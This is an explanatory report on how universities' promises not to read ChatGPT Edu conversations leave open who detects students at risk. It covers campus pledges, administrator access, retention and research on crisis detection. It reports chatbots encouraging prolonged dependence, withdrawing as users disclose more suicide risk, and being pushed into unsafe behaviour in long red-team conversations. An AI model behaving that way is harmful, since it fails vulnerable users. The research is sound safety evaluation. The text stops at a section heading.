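# Who detects harm when institutions promise not to read chatbot conversations

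## How an institution's chatbot is run, and who could notice harm

Universities, schools and employers buy access to AI assistants such as ChatGPT for their students or staff, and often promise not to read the conversations. Most conversations are presumably about coursework or office business, but some users write about suicide, abuse or wanting to hurt someone. An institution that keeps its promise will not see those messages. Whether anyone else will see them and be able to help depends on how the service works and what each party has agreed to do.

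The main American case is California State University (CSU), a public system of 23 campuses. In early 2025 it signed a contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for educational institutions. The contract covered nearly 470,000 students and about 63,000 faculty and staff for 18 months and cost about $17 million, according to the Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students’ Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026). CSU renewed in May 2026 for three years at $13 million a year. At the time of the renewal, it was OpenAI's largest partnership with a higher education institution, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). Roughly 47% of staff and students have activated their accounts, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026), or about 250,000 people by the association's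 headcount. San José State University (SJSU) has told its users that the new licence also lets recent graduates keep their access for a year.

In November 2026 the University of California (UC), the state's other large public system, also signed an agreement with OpenAI, at $1.2 million a year, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). All UC students and faculty will get ChatGPT Edu, despite faculty objections reported in LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026).

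CSU does not review the conversations. Its chief information officer, Ed Clark, told Rebecca Ruiz and Chase DiBenedetto for Mashable's *ChatGPT on campus* (2025) that the reason was privacy, which students had worried about. Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT Edu FAQ* also tells users that the university does not review their conversations, and promises that it will collect only basic statistics on adoption. Ruiz and DiBenedetto noted that, as a result, no human was watching in real time for signs of danger, such as questions about suicide. Clark also said that administrators had suggested a partial remedy to OpenAI, automatic pop-ups for users who show "repeated patterns" of troubling behavior, and that the company had said it would look into the idea. Nobody on campus except the student would know that such a pop-up had appeared.

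The safer finding is that CSU staff do not look at students' chats as a matter of policy, although somebody with the right permissions could. The broader finding, that no human watches, rested on official statements that neither OpenAI nor university administrators had access to a student's chat history. Yet Clark said in the same interview that the university could request that history in a legal matter. OpenAI's documents now describe broad powers for administrators and automated checks by the company itself.

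CSU also could not have read everything, even if it had wanted to. By Clark's figures, more than 140,000 people had activated accounts in September 2025 and averaged four interactions a day, or about 560,000 in total. Reading them at ten seconds each would take nearly 200 people working full time, and the number of accounts has grown a good deal since. At this scale, any arrangement that covers every message has to start with a computer program.

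### From the keyboard to the stored log

The *user* is the student or employee who types messages to the assistant. The *deployer* is the institution that gives its members access to the assistant, here CSU. The *vendor* is the company that runs the assistant and sells access to the deployer, here OpenAI. The deployer's accounts are in a *workspace*, a separate area of the vendor's service with its own settings. *Outside helpers* are people or services that could step in if they knew about the harm: campus counsellors, relatives, friends, the police, or the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which Americans can call or text.

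Suppose a student at Chico State, one of the CSU campuses, types late at night, "I don't think I can keep doing this." As the student types, only the student and anyone looking at the screen can see the message. But the student has signed in with a university account, so the message is tied to an identifiable person from the start. The message is then encrypted on its way to OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, so anyone who intercepts it can't read it.

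On OpenAI's servers, the model, the program that generates the replies, processes the student's sentence along with the earlier conversation and instructions that the student never sees. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mashable that ChatGPT Edu has the same default guardrails as the public version, including back-end prompts meant to keep the chatbot out of harmful conversations. The reply that appears on the student's screen may offer sympathy, a crisis number, or advice on time management. Cal Poly, another CSU campus, warns its users that ChatGPT "cannot detect emergencies nor contact emergency services" and gives them the numbers for 911, 988 and its own counselling service.

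The text may also pass through a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, such as "possible suicide risk" or "none". ConductAtlas' *Automated Content Classification of Business Data* reproduces a clause in which OpenAI reserves the right to run classifiers on any business data, and OpenAI counts what people type into ChatGPT Edu as business data. The classifier outputs a label about the conversation, which OpenAI says contains none of the conversation itself. A *flag* is a classifier's mark that a conversation may need attention. A *false positive* is a flag on a conversation that holds no real danger; the Chico student, for example, may mean an organic chemistry course. In *human review*, a person reads the flagged conversation to judge whether the flag is right. OpenAI permits human review of business data only under conditions that differ by service.

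*Retention* means keeping a log of prompts and answers after the vendor has processed them. OpenAI states in its guidance for business customers that chats stay in the user's account until the user deletes them, though the owner of an Enterprise workspace (the version for companies) can set a fixed period of at least 90 days. Edu customers also control how long OpenAI keeps their data. Students can choose a "temporary chat", which leaves no saved history. Some customers obtain *zero data retention*, under which the vendor does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this on its API platform, which programmers use to connect their own software to its models. Keeping a log does not help someone in danger if nobody reads it at the time, though months later it may show a family or a court what happened.

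OpenAI's description of who can open the log has changed since Clark's interview. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks revisions to companies' terms, recorded new wording on OpenAI's enterprise privacy page in May 2026. The page had previously stated that within an organisation "only end users can view their conversations." Under the new text, workspace administrators can view, export and delete them. OpenAI also widened its grounds for keeping deleted chats beyond 30 days. Previously, the only ground was legal duty, but it may now also keep them when reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns that administrators of Edu accounts may have similar access, subject to the organisation's configuration and the law. It is hard to tell from the new wording alone whether administrators were technically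 unable to view conversations before or the earlier page described their access badly.

An institution may be able to open conversations without routinely doing so. At Chico State, IT administrators work with account details and totals, such as the number of daily active users, according to the campus's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions*. The number of messages could double without anyone learning what they were about. The campus allows targeted access for binding legal requests and serious cybersecurity threats, after its lawyers have reviewed the case, but does not list a student in danger as a reason for access.

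CSU treats conversations with ChatGPT Edu with the same confidentiality as email, Google Workspace or Microsoft Office, according to Cal State Fullerton's *Introducing ChatGPT Edu*. The comparison is reasonable as a standard for privacy but not for noticing harm, because an email usually has a human recipient and a message to a chatbot does not. If the Chico student had sent that sentence to a roommate or a lecturer, a person would have read it, and the university's decision not to read email would have made little difference.

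### The kinds of harm

"Harm" covers several situations here, and an arrangement that suits one can be useless or damaging in another.

People usually think of risk to oneself, such as suicidal thoughts, self-injury, or a crisis that builds over weeks. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide in 2025, first used ChatGPT for homework. In such cases, the person in danger is also the person whose privacy is at stake, so consent is possible. The assistant can urge the student to call someone, and the student can agree.

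That leeway is smaller when the user threatens somebody else. The possible victim never agreed to any trade between privacy and safety and probably does not know that the conversation exists. A user who is planning violence has strong reasons not to tell anyone, so a message encouraging him to seek support may be inadequate or the wrong response altogether.

A user who describes abuse may be describing their own or someone else's, such as a younger sibling's. Intervening can also cause harm. An abuser who learns that someone has talked may retaliate, and an official may make the decision for a student who wanted to understand her options.

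Misuse of the tool is a different problem, since the user is trying to get the assistant to help with something harmful. OpenAI bars scams and the promotion of suicide or self-harm, among other things, and reports attempts to upload child sexual abuse material. It describes using both real-time classifiers and human review. The vendor has its own reasons to look for misuse, whatever the deployer wants. But a system designed to catch rule-breakers responds with measures such as blocking content, which do little for someone in despair.

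The assistant's replies can also cause harm, by encouraging a delusion or keeping a lonely student typing, even when the student's own messages look unremarkable. For their Mashable report, Ruiz and DiBenedetto posed as a lonely first-year student waiting to see a campus counsellor. The free public version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, responded with empathy and offered to draw up a self-care plan or "just keep talking for a bit". Katie Hurley of The Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention nonprofit, reviewed the exchange and called a chatbot's offer to listen "deceptive and potentially dangerous". Her organisation wants any conversation about mental health to end with a handover to a person. This was one exchange with a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. But it illustrates why checking only the user's messages would miss this kind of harm,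 since the evidence is in the replies. A model that has misread a conversation also can't be relied on to detect its mistake.

### Observing, detecting, judging, acting

People use the word "monitoring" for at least four activities. *Observing* means that a person reads the text or a program processes it. *Detecting* is flagging a message as a possible sign of danger. *Judging* is deciding whether the danger is real and how urgent it is. *Acting* is responding to it, which may mean *escalation* (passing the concern to someone who can help, such as a counsellor, a relative or the police).

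A classifier might observe the Chico student's sentence and detect possible danger within a second. Judging whether the danger is real takes longer. A reviewer would want the earlier messages and, ideally, facts from outside the chat, such as whether the student already sees a counsellor or whether a roommate is home. If the reviewer concludes that the danger is real, she still needs the student's name and location, and someone to call who will answer at two in the morning.

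In practice, these activities can happen separately. The pop-ups CSU asked for would require a program to observe, detect and act without a person judging in between. When police obtain a chat history, someone observes the text because a suspicion already exists, so the detection happened elsewhere. Cal Poly's warning conflates detecting emergencies with contacting emergency services. Its statement that ChatGPT cannot detect emergencies is too strong if taken literally, because the vendor runs classifiers over text, but the warning is sound as advice not to rely on the service.

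A *confidentiality pledge* is a deployer's public statement that it will not read or monitor individual conversations. By making it, the deployer gives up one of the four activities, observing. The pledge alone does not stop the vendor's classifiers, nor does it require the vendor to run any or to tell anyone what they find. This leaves open who detects, judges and acts on possible harm when the deployer does not observe.

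No party is well placed both to detect harm and to respond to it. OpenAI has the text and can detect harm, but it does not know the student. CSU has counsellors and may know where the student lives, but it has chosen not to have the text. The crisis line can help at any hour, but only once somebody calls. In Clark's account from 2025, CSU left most of the work to the user. It advised students in its technology policies not to rely on ChatGPT for professional advice, particularly on mental health, and pointed them to campus services and 988. It was also considering mandatory training on generative AI and mental health, which San Diego State University had already introduced. Such measures may well help a student who recognises the danger and is willing to call, but they do not protect someone whom another student is planning to hurt.

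## What a promise not to read conversations covers

In a confidentiality pledge, a university usually makes clear that its staff will not routinely read people's conversations. Users can easily assume the pledge also means that nobody could open a chat, that no program scans it, or that it is gone once they delete it. Those are separate promises, and most universities have made only some of them.

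### Seven things that can happen to a conversation

*Reading* means that a person looks at the text. San Diego State University's *SDSU Statement on Generative AI (GenAI) Privacy* rules this out, with a few exceptions, for both the campus and the wider CSU system when people use ChatGPT Edu, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. *Being able to read* means that somebody has permission to look at the text, or could get it, even if they never use it, just as a caretaker with a master key can enter every room in a residence hall without ever doing so.

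*Automated scanning* means a program searches the text for something, such as a credit card number or a sign of suicide risk. A university can truthfully tell students that no employee reads their chats while a program scans every one. The program may belong to the university or to the vendor, and OpenAI has reserved the right to run classifiers on business data. Stanislaus State, another CSU campus, tells users in *What are the privacy and security policies for ChatGPT?* that conversations "are not monitored". The question above that answer is only about CSU, but a student skimming the page could reasonably conclude that OpenAI does not monitor conversations either.

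*Collecting metadata* means recording facts about a conversation other than its text, such as who wrote, the days they wrote, the number of messages and the tools they used. *Retaining* means keeping a log of the text. *Disclosing* means giving the text to someone who did not already have it, such as a court, a journalist or a parent.

*Training* means using the text to adjust a model, so traces of the text could influence later answers to other people. Universities are firmest about training. San Diego State, the University of Colorado and Duke all promise that OpenAI will not train its models on their users' chats. The promise matters to a researcher with unpublished data, but it doesn't affect whether anyone notices a student in danger or who on campus can see what she wrote.

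### How the campus pledges differ

The University of Colorado system signed a three-year agreement with OpenAI in January 2026, according to CU Boulder. Each of its four campuses has its own workspace and its own description of the arrangement. The Colorado Springs campus (UCCS)'s *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* is more open than Boulder's version about when the university may look at conversations. Duke, a private university in North Carolina, offers both ChatGPT Edu and its own platform. In Duke University's *Privacy by Design*, chief information security officer Nick Tripp says that "by policy" nobody at Duke opens individual AI conversations, except in the "limited and extraordinary circumstances" that its acceptable use policy describes.

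| | San Diego State University | CU Boulder | UCCS | Duke University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reading by staff | No | No | No | No |
| Grounds for opening a chat | Legal order; critical cybersecurity threat | "Legal or compliance purposes" | Audits in "isolated and limited cases"; records requests; court orders; inquiries into possible policy violations | Legal compulsion; technical faults; a review that the university's leaders approve |
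| Who decides or searches | Lawyers check the request, then IT security staff search | IT security staff ask OpenAI for the data | Not named | President and executive vice president, unless the law compels access |
| Data on use | Totals, plus basic account information | Each user's name, message count and rank, among other fields | "Basic use statistics", published only as totals | Not described |
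| Notice to the user | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised | Normally, before access |
| Training OpenAI's models | No | No | No | No |

San Diego State's campus statement makes the narrowest exceptions, with only two, but the rules for the whole California State University (CSU) system are looser. CSU's *Guidelines for Safe and Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* put ChatGPT under the same policy as its other technology services, and refer to "legal and operational obligations that require access to user data". Under that policy, the *Information Security Responsible Use Policy* (2022), system administrators may have to view files during maintenance. Staff may also open another person's account for several reasons, including work that an approved CSU official authorises and supervises. A student who reads only the campus statement won't expect these further exceptions, and it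 isn't clear whether the statement or the system policy would prevail.

Colorado differs most on metadata. Boulder tells users that it "cannot see individual conversations", but it lists the data it can see. According to CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu*, the university collects each user's name, email address and department, the first and last days of activity in a reporting period, the number of messages sent, and the user's rank by number of messages (for example, "5th highest sender"). The data stay available for a rolling 90 days, and the university uses them to study adoption and fix faults. UCCS promises to publish its statistics only in aggregate, but this doesn't limit what it collects. San Diego State limits itself to "non-identifiable, aggregated measures", although the same statement lets administrators see basic account information, which presumably identifies people.

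Such data would do little to help a student in danger, because a jump from 20 messages a week to 300 could come from a crisis or from work on a dissertation. Metadata can still reveal what people are doing. At Oxford, a researcher named Rocher could see which projects colleagues had been working on in ChatGPT Edu, how often they had used them and when the conversations began. He worked out that a student was writing an article for submission, according to Briefly's *ChatGPT Edu feature reveals researchers' project metadata across universities (exclusive)*. Boulder's list counts a user's projects without naming them, so it would reveal less.

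The right to audit has caused more trouble in Colorado than the metadata has. It appears in the university system's announcement of the deal, so it presumably applies at Boulder too, even though Boulder's FAQ does not mention audits. Government Technology's *CU Boulder Community Raises Concerns Over ChatGPT Edu Deal* pointed out that the agreement does not name the employees who may carry out an audit. By the end of March 2026, more than 700 people had signed a letter of dissent calling for explicit limits on data use and an auditing process that students and faculty could check. That seems a fair request, since it is hard to hold anyone to a promise of "limited" audits when nobody knows who approves them.

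CU Boulder does have older rules that require approval from named officials. Under its acceptable use policy (2015), the Dean of Students must agree before anyone opens an undergraduate's files without consent, unless the law or an emergency requires it. The Dean of the Graduate School must agree for a graduate student's files. But the policy covers information on "university-owned IT resources", and the chats are on OpenAI's servers, so it is unclear whether the policy protects them.

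Duke University restricts reviews more through who must approve them than through the permitted grounds, which are broad and include protecting Duke's legal interests and enforcing its other policies. Unless the law compels a review, the president and the executive vice president must both explicitly approve it. Duke's lawyers also normally notify the person before anyone opens the records. According to *ChatGPT Edu*, an article by Belgaumi, a student intern in Duke's IT office, an employee who looks without high-level approval could be fired.

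### What OpenAI's Compliance Platform makes possible

ChatGPT Edu gives a university more access than most students would expect from these pledges. This access comes mainly through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, which sends workspace records to the customer's own software. The customer may use that software to find evidence in lawsuits, stop leaks of sensitive data, or spot security threats. When OpenAI launched the first version for companies, the records included conversations, uploaded files and "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user between chats, according to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*.

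The platform is now also available to Edu workspaces. According to OpenAI, a university needs a digital key with the right permission to get the messages, and only a workspace owner can grant that permission. Software with the key can then download the messages. An ordinary administrator can grant access to some other logs, such as records of sign-ins. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously and store them under their own rules. A university that does this could still have a copy of a chat long after the student has deleted it and OpenAI has erased its own copy.

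Students can also lock a chat with a PIN. The lock works inside ChatGPT, so it may stop a roommate who picks up the laptop, but OpenAI still includes messages from locked chats in the logs. A student could easily assume that the lock protects the chat from everyone.

None of this shows that San Diego State, Colorado or Duke has given anyone permission to download messages, and their pledges don't mention the permission. Boulder says its security staff ask OpenAI for specific data when they need it, which would fit a campus without the permission but doesn't prove that Boulder lacks it. Even a campus that had switched on the message logs would not necessarily be monitoring them for danger. The only outside product that OpenAI lists as supporting its new message logs is Relativity, which lawyers use to search for evidence. A university that wanted live alerts for its counsellors would probably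 have to build them itself.

The workspace may also contain student conversations from before the university was involved. San Diego State University's *ChatGPT Edu* says that people with free accounts would be asked at their first sign-in to archive their existing chats or move them into the campus workspace. Students who moved their chats put personal conversations under the university's settings.

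### Promises kept by policy and promises kept by design

The pledges compared here are all matters of policy, so they rely on people with access to choose not to read the conversations. Several sound as though the system's technical design makes reading them impossible.

A dispute at the University of South Carolina shows how being unable to read chats gets confused with not being allowed to. The Daily Gamecock's *USC paid $1.5 million for a tool that can spy on students* (2025), a student column published in September, objected that administrators of educational accounts could view users' chats, whatever the university intended. The university replied in a guest column in the same paper, *USC’s partnership with OpenAI provides foundation to build on* (2025), that it "cannot and will not look" at what people type. The column added that no employee "has the right" to see another person's activity,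 and that access was possible only through a legal process such as a subpoena. If a subpoena can produce the chats, "cannot" here means that employees are not allowed to look.

Boulder uses "cannot" in the same loose way. San Diego State goes further and describes monitoring as "contrary to the enhanced privacy architecture" of the tools, although OpenAI built the Compliance Platform for this kind of access. Where the chats are stored matters little if the customer can download them, but a student who works for Duke reasoned on a Duke University blog that nobody from Duke would be looking at the chats because OpenAI, not Duke, stores them.

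Zero data retention comes much closer to a promise kept by design. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in 2025, the order could not apply to the chats of customers with this arrangement because OpenAI had not stored them. Ordinary ChatGPT has to store conversations to show users their history. OpenAI also lets customers control their own encryption keys. That may protect a university's data from other people, but it doesn't prevent the university from reading the conversations, since it would hold the keys.

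A promise enforced by policy rather than technical design can still be quite valuable. An employee who breaks Duke's rule risks losing their job, and may leave a trail because OpenAI logs every authenticated request to the compliance system. A policy also leaves it possible to open a conversation when a student has disappeared and her friends are frightened, which a design that locked everyone out would prevent.

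### Four hard cases

If a reporter asked the University of Colorado for every chat in which a student mentioned suicide, the request would probably fail. The university's *Colorado Open Records Act (CORA) Appendix A* forbids the release of student records unless the student waives the protection, but this rule covers chats only if they count as student records. The university's *Colorado Open Records Act (CORA)* (2026) also requires people who request correspondence to name the parties and the dates, and it does not require the university to analyse its records to answer them.

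Employees have less protection. UCCS warns staff that what they write in ChatGPT Edu on university business may be a public record. States have handled requests for such records differently. In Washington, a radio reporter obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations, according to WPSU (2026), while a ruling in Pennsylvania restricted access. Kentucky's attorney general let Louisville withhold the chat histories of the mayor's office. The decision, *25-ORD-365* (2025), treats officials' prompts as notes and ChatGPT's answers as preliminary drafts, but only because city policy required a person to review every answer. Whether California agencies must keep and release prompts was still an open question in May 2026, according to the California Special Districts Association (2026).

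A records request can also lead someone to read conversations even if nothing is disclosed, because somebody has to separate the public material from the private. San Diego State University tells student assistants to use one ChatGPT account for both their studies and their campus jobs. If a request covered that work, an official might have to look through an account that also contains the student's personal conversations.

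A court can also order a company to keep chats it would otherwise delete. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang gave OpenAI such an order in May 2025 because the chats might be evidence in a copyright suit by the New York Times. Lubbe and Epstein (2025), in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy*, worried about survivors of sexual assault who had confided in the chatbot before telling anyone else. A lawyer could use a survivor's first, confused questions to attack her later account, and the transcript would not have the legal protection of a therapist's notes.

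The order did not cover Edu accounts. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, although in October it was still storing some from the preceding months. A later demand for a sample of 20 million conversations also left out Edu accounts, according to OpenAI. If a student used a personal account instead of an Edu account that summer, her messages would have stayed on OpenAI's servers even after she deleted them.

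But Edu users were exempt because of the scope of one order, and another court's order could include them. Boulder says OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, except when it has a legal obligation to keep them, and none of these pledges would stop a court from demanding one person's conversations. Preserving chats also doesn't mean that anyone reads them. OpenAI could have kept a student's message for months under the order without anyone noticing that she was in danger.

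The wording of the pledges matters most in misconduct inquiries. Suppose a lecturer suspects that ChatGPT wrote a student's essay and wants to see the chats. None of these universities lets him open them himself, and Duke University tells students that instructors "will not be able to actively monitor" their chats. The rules for an official inquiry differ by university. UCCS expressly allows access for investigations of "potential policy violations", and its student code of conduct applies to ChatGPT. Boulder's word "compliance" might cover such a case. At Duke the president would have to agree, which seems unlikely over an essay. San Diego State lists no such ground, so opening the chats would break its statement even if the looser CSU policy allowed it.

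Suppose a student comes to the residence office at eleven at night. She has seen her roommate writing to ChatGPT about suicide, and she asks staff to look at the conversation. San Diego State's statement wouldn't allow them to, because its exceptions don't include danger to a person. UCCS could perhaps call it an "isolated and limited" case. Duke staff would have to reach the university's two most senior approvers quickly. Boulder's 2015 policy allows emergency access to protect health and safety, and requires only that someone notify the campus security officer, who logs it. But that policy may not cover chats on OpenAI's servers. UNC-Chapel Hill's technology policy is clearer, listing emergencies that threaten health or safety among the reasons for retrieving information.

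Even with a clear rule, staff would need someone who could retrieve the messages at that hour. They can still do a good deal without the messages. The roommate's report is already a warning, and no pledge prevents a residence adviser from knocking on the door or calling a counsellor. FERPA separately allows some emergency disclosures of student records. The pledge matters most when nobody else has seen the conversation.

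### What an accurate pledge would have to say

An accurate pledge would cover all seven acts and make clear who does each one. For an imaginary campus, it might read:

> Our staff do not read your conversations in their ordinary work. The owner of our workspace could give someone permission to download them, including locked chats. On 1 December 2026 nobody had that permission. OpenAI's software may check conversations automatically, but we do not see the results. We record your name, the days on which you use ChatGPT and how many messages you send, and we delete these records after 90 days. When you delete a chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days unless it has a legal, safety or security reason to keep it. OpenAI does not train its models on your chats. We will open a conversation only if a court orders it, a public-records request for work documents requires it, or the Dean of Students believes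 someone's life is in danger. We will tell you if we have opened one, unless the law forbids it. Nobody here monitors conversations for emergencies. If you are in crisis, you can call or text 988.

The date matters because the settings and the product change. For example, OpenAI reworded its description of administrators' controls in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* (2026). A university could also publish a list of its settings and keep that list up to date. Chico State's *Overview of ChatGPT Edu Workspace Settings* already does some of this by listing the campus's choices on security, sharing and privacy.

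Another campus might reasonably leave out the sentence about danger to life, perhaps because it fears that students would stop confiding in anything the university provides. It would then have to tell students that staff will not open a conversation even in an emergency. San Diego State's list of exceptions only implies this, so a worried roommate would have to infer it from what the list omits.

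## Automated detection by the assistant and the vendor

Even where no university employee opens a chat, software processes every message a student sends. The assistant processes each message to answer it, and the vendor may also run a classifier on the same text. Either program could detect a sign of danger. The assistant can respond with sympathy, ask a question or give the number of a crisis line, and the student may be the only person who ever knows. The classifier sends its label to the vendor, and the student usually doesn't see it.

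### What the assistant notices

Early tests of how chatbots handle suicide mostly used single questions. In 2025, researchers led by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*. All three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. The researchers did not test longer exchanges, although a student in trouble may well say so only after an hour of help with statistics.

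Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested whole conversations. The team came from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, and Sentio University, which trains therapists. They wrote statements that each expressed one of seven known risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, an earlier attempt or a diagnosis of depression, and arranged the statements in five random orders to make five fictional clients. In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played these clients. Each put a statement into their own words, sent it to the model, and judged the reply before moving on to the next. They judged 829 replies in total.

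Participants marked whether each reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the user to seek help, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited the user to keep talking. The replies came from OLMo-2-32b, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, not from ChatGPT. The team chose it because its training data and code are public, so other researchers can look for the causes of its behavior. It performed about as well as GPT-4o mini on academic benchmarks, so it is much weaker than the models students use now.

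OLMo nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the user to seek help. It gave a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited the user to keep talking in only 14%. The invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a user mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first disclosure to 0.8% at the seventh. Therapists are taught to do the reverse. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* explains that asking someone directly about suicide does not plant the idea and may make it less likely.

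The cause of the decline is unclear. Every turn added another risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of a more worrying one. The researchers also used only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors.

The results on naming the risk are more relevant to detection. On the first turn, the model named the risk about 85% of the time when the client mentioned past self-injury, but only about 27% of the time for past suicidal thoughts. A reply can show that the model detected the danger without naming it. The odds that it would give a specific resource were 27 times higher for suicidal thoughts than for hopelessness, so it was clearly responding to something in those messages, and the 27% figure doesn't mean that it missed the rest. The odds of naming the risk also rose by 62% about every two turns.

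For current models, the best evidence comes from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, the clinicians finalised a weighted list of about ten things a good reply should do, starting from a language model's draft. The researchers ran 25 models through the conversations, and three AI judges, some of which were also being tested, marked the final replies. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with the clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

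The median model scored 71.4% of the available marks and the best scored 88.4%. On recognising the crisis, the median was 82.5% and the best 93.3%, but Llama 4 Maverick scored only 20.2%. How well an assistant recognises a crisis therefore depends heavily on which model the vendor runs. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the three judges, so a model whose own replies are poor at recognising a crisis can still be useful for checking a conversation against a list.

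In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one of the clinicians' criteria for directing the user to help. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though in some the model had dropped it by the final reply. Models also did little better when the danger was more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

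One model failed by returning no text in 7.5% of conversations, though a simple test of refusals would have counted this as success. The empty responses occurred in 34.2% of the conversations with an escalating pattern but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so whatever filter caused them was reacting far more to agitation than to suicidal plans.

*DistressBench* is limited because its conversations are simulated and longer replies tended to score higher. Every user in it is also in some kind of distress, so it can measure how often models miss a crisis but not how often they detect one that isn't there. Other tests include users without any risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of a test called VERA-MH, used 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, with users at four levels of suicide risk, including "none". Such a test can also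 show whether a chatbot treats an ordinary bad week as an emergency.

### Long conversations

Most multi-turn conversations in *DistressBench* had only three user messages, but models still scored lower on them than on single messages (68.5% against 74.2%). Rein and colleagues could not establish why. They tried to find when replies got worse, but withdrew that part of the study because the clinicians' turn-by-turn ratings agreed barely more than they would by chance. They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to push Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into unsafe behaviour and succeeded in 18. This is weak evidence about ordinary students, who aren't trying to break the model, but it shows that a model that passes short tests can still fail in long conversations.

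After Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", FOX 10 Phoenix reported. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the reliability of its newest models above 95% on a set of difficult long conversations. On more than 1,000 hard cases about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored GPT-5 as following its desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

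A student may also mention something worrying in one chat and ask a related question in another a week later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" for such cases. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39% across separate conversations, and a related update improved them by 50% within long conversations. OpenAI did not publish the rates it started from, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

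A university's promise about who may read "conversations" might not cover safety summaries, such as a note that a student seemed suicidal. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and did not say whether it writes them for Edu accounts.

Cal Poly's *ChatGPT Edu Key Health & Safety Information* says that ChatGPT cannot detect emergencies. If "emergency" includes a suicidal crisis, that claim doesn't fit this evidence, because most current models recognise most of the crises in test scenarios written by clinicians. The university would be more accurate if it told students that ChatGPT may notice they are in danger and suggest help, that it can also miss the signs, and that nobody at Cal Poly will know either way.

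### How a classifier turns text into a flag

A classifier has a narrower job than the assistant, since it doesn't have to write a reply. Its developers usually train it on thousands of messages that people have labelled, for example as "suicide risk" or "none", until its labels mostly match the human ones.

To assess the Chico State student's message, "I don't think I can keep doing this," the classifier first converts it into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. From these it calculates a score for each category, which might be 0.6 out of 1 for suicide risk. It flags the message if the score is above a *threshold*, a cut-off that someone at the vendor has chosen. A score of 0.6 would be flagged with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.8, in which case the vendor couldn't tell the student's message from an ordinary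 homework question.

Three measures describe how well the classifier works. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right. With a lower threshold, the classifier flags more real cases and more harmless ones, which raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

An audit of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, shows how much the choice of threshold can affect the number of conversations flagged. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 10,000 real conversations from September 2025 four times each for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The model flagged 576 conversations because one positive result was enough. Requiring at least three would have reduced that to 258. The 318 extra flags uncovered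 no conversation in which someone at risk had gone without crisis information.

Context also matters, because "this is going to kill me" means something different after three messages about a breakup than it does about an exam. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) proposes a system in which a small, cheap classifier reads each message along with the preceding conversation and labels it "safe", "self-harm" or "harm to others". A slower reasoning step then separates real danger from metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events. Only confirmed risks start the escalation procedure. This saves money because the slower step doesn't have to examine every message, but that step cannot catch cases the classifier has missed.

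Classifiers miss some language even with context. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who made up a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm and their strength. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it.

For ChatGPT in general, OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and tools that match files against known prohibited material, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff then assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, which OpenAI says is important because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance.

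### What OpenAI may do with campus chats

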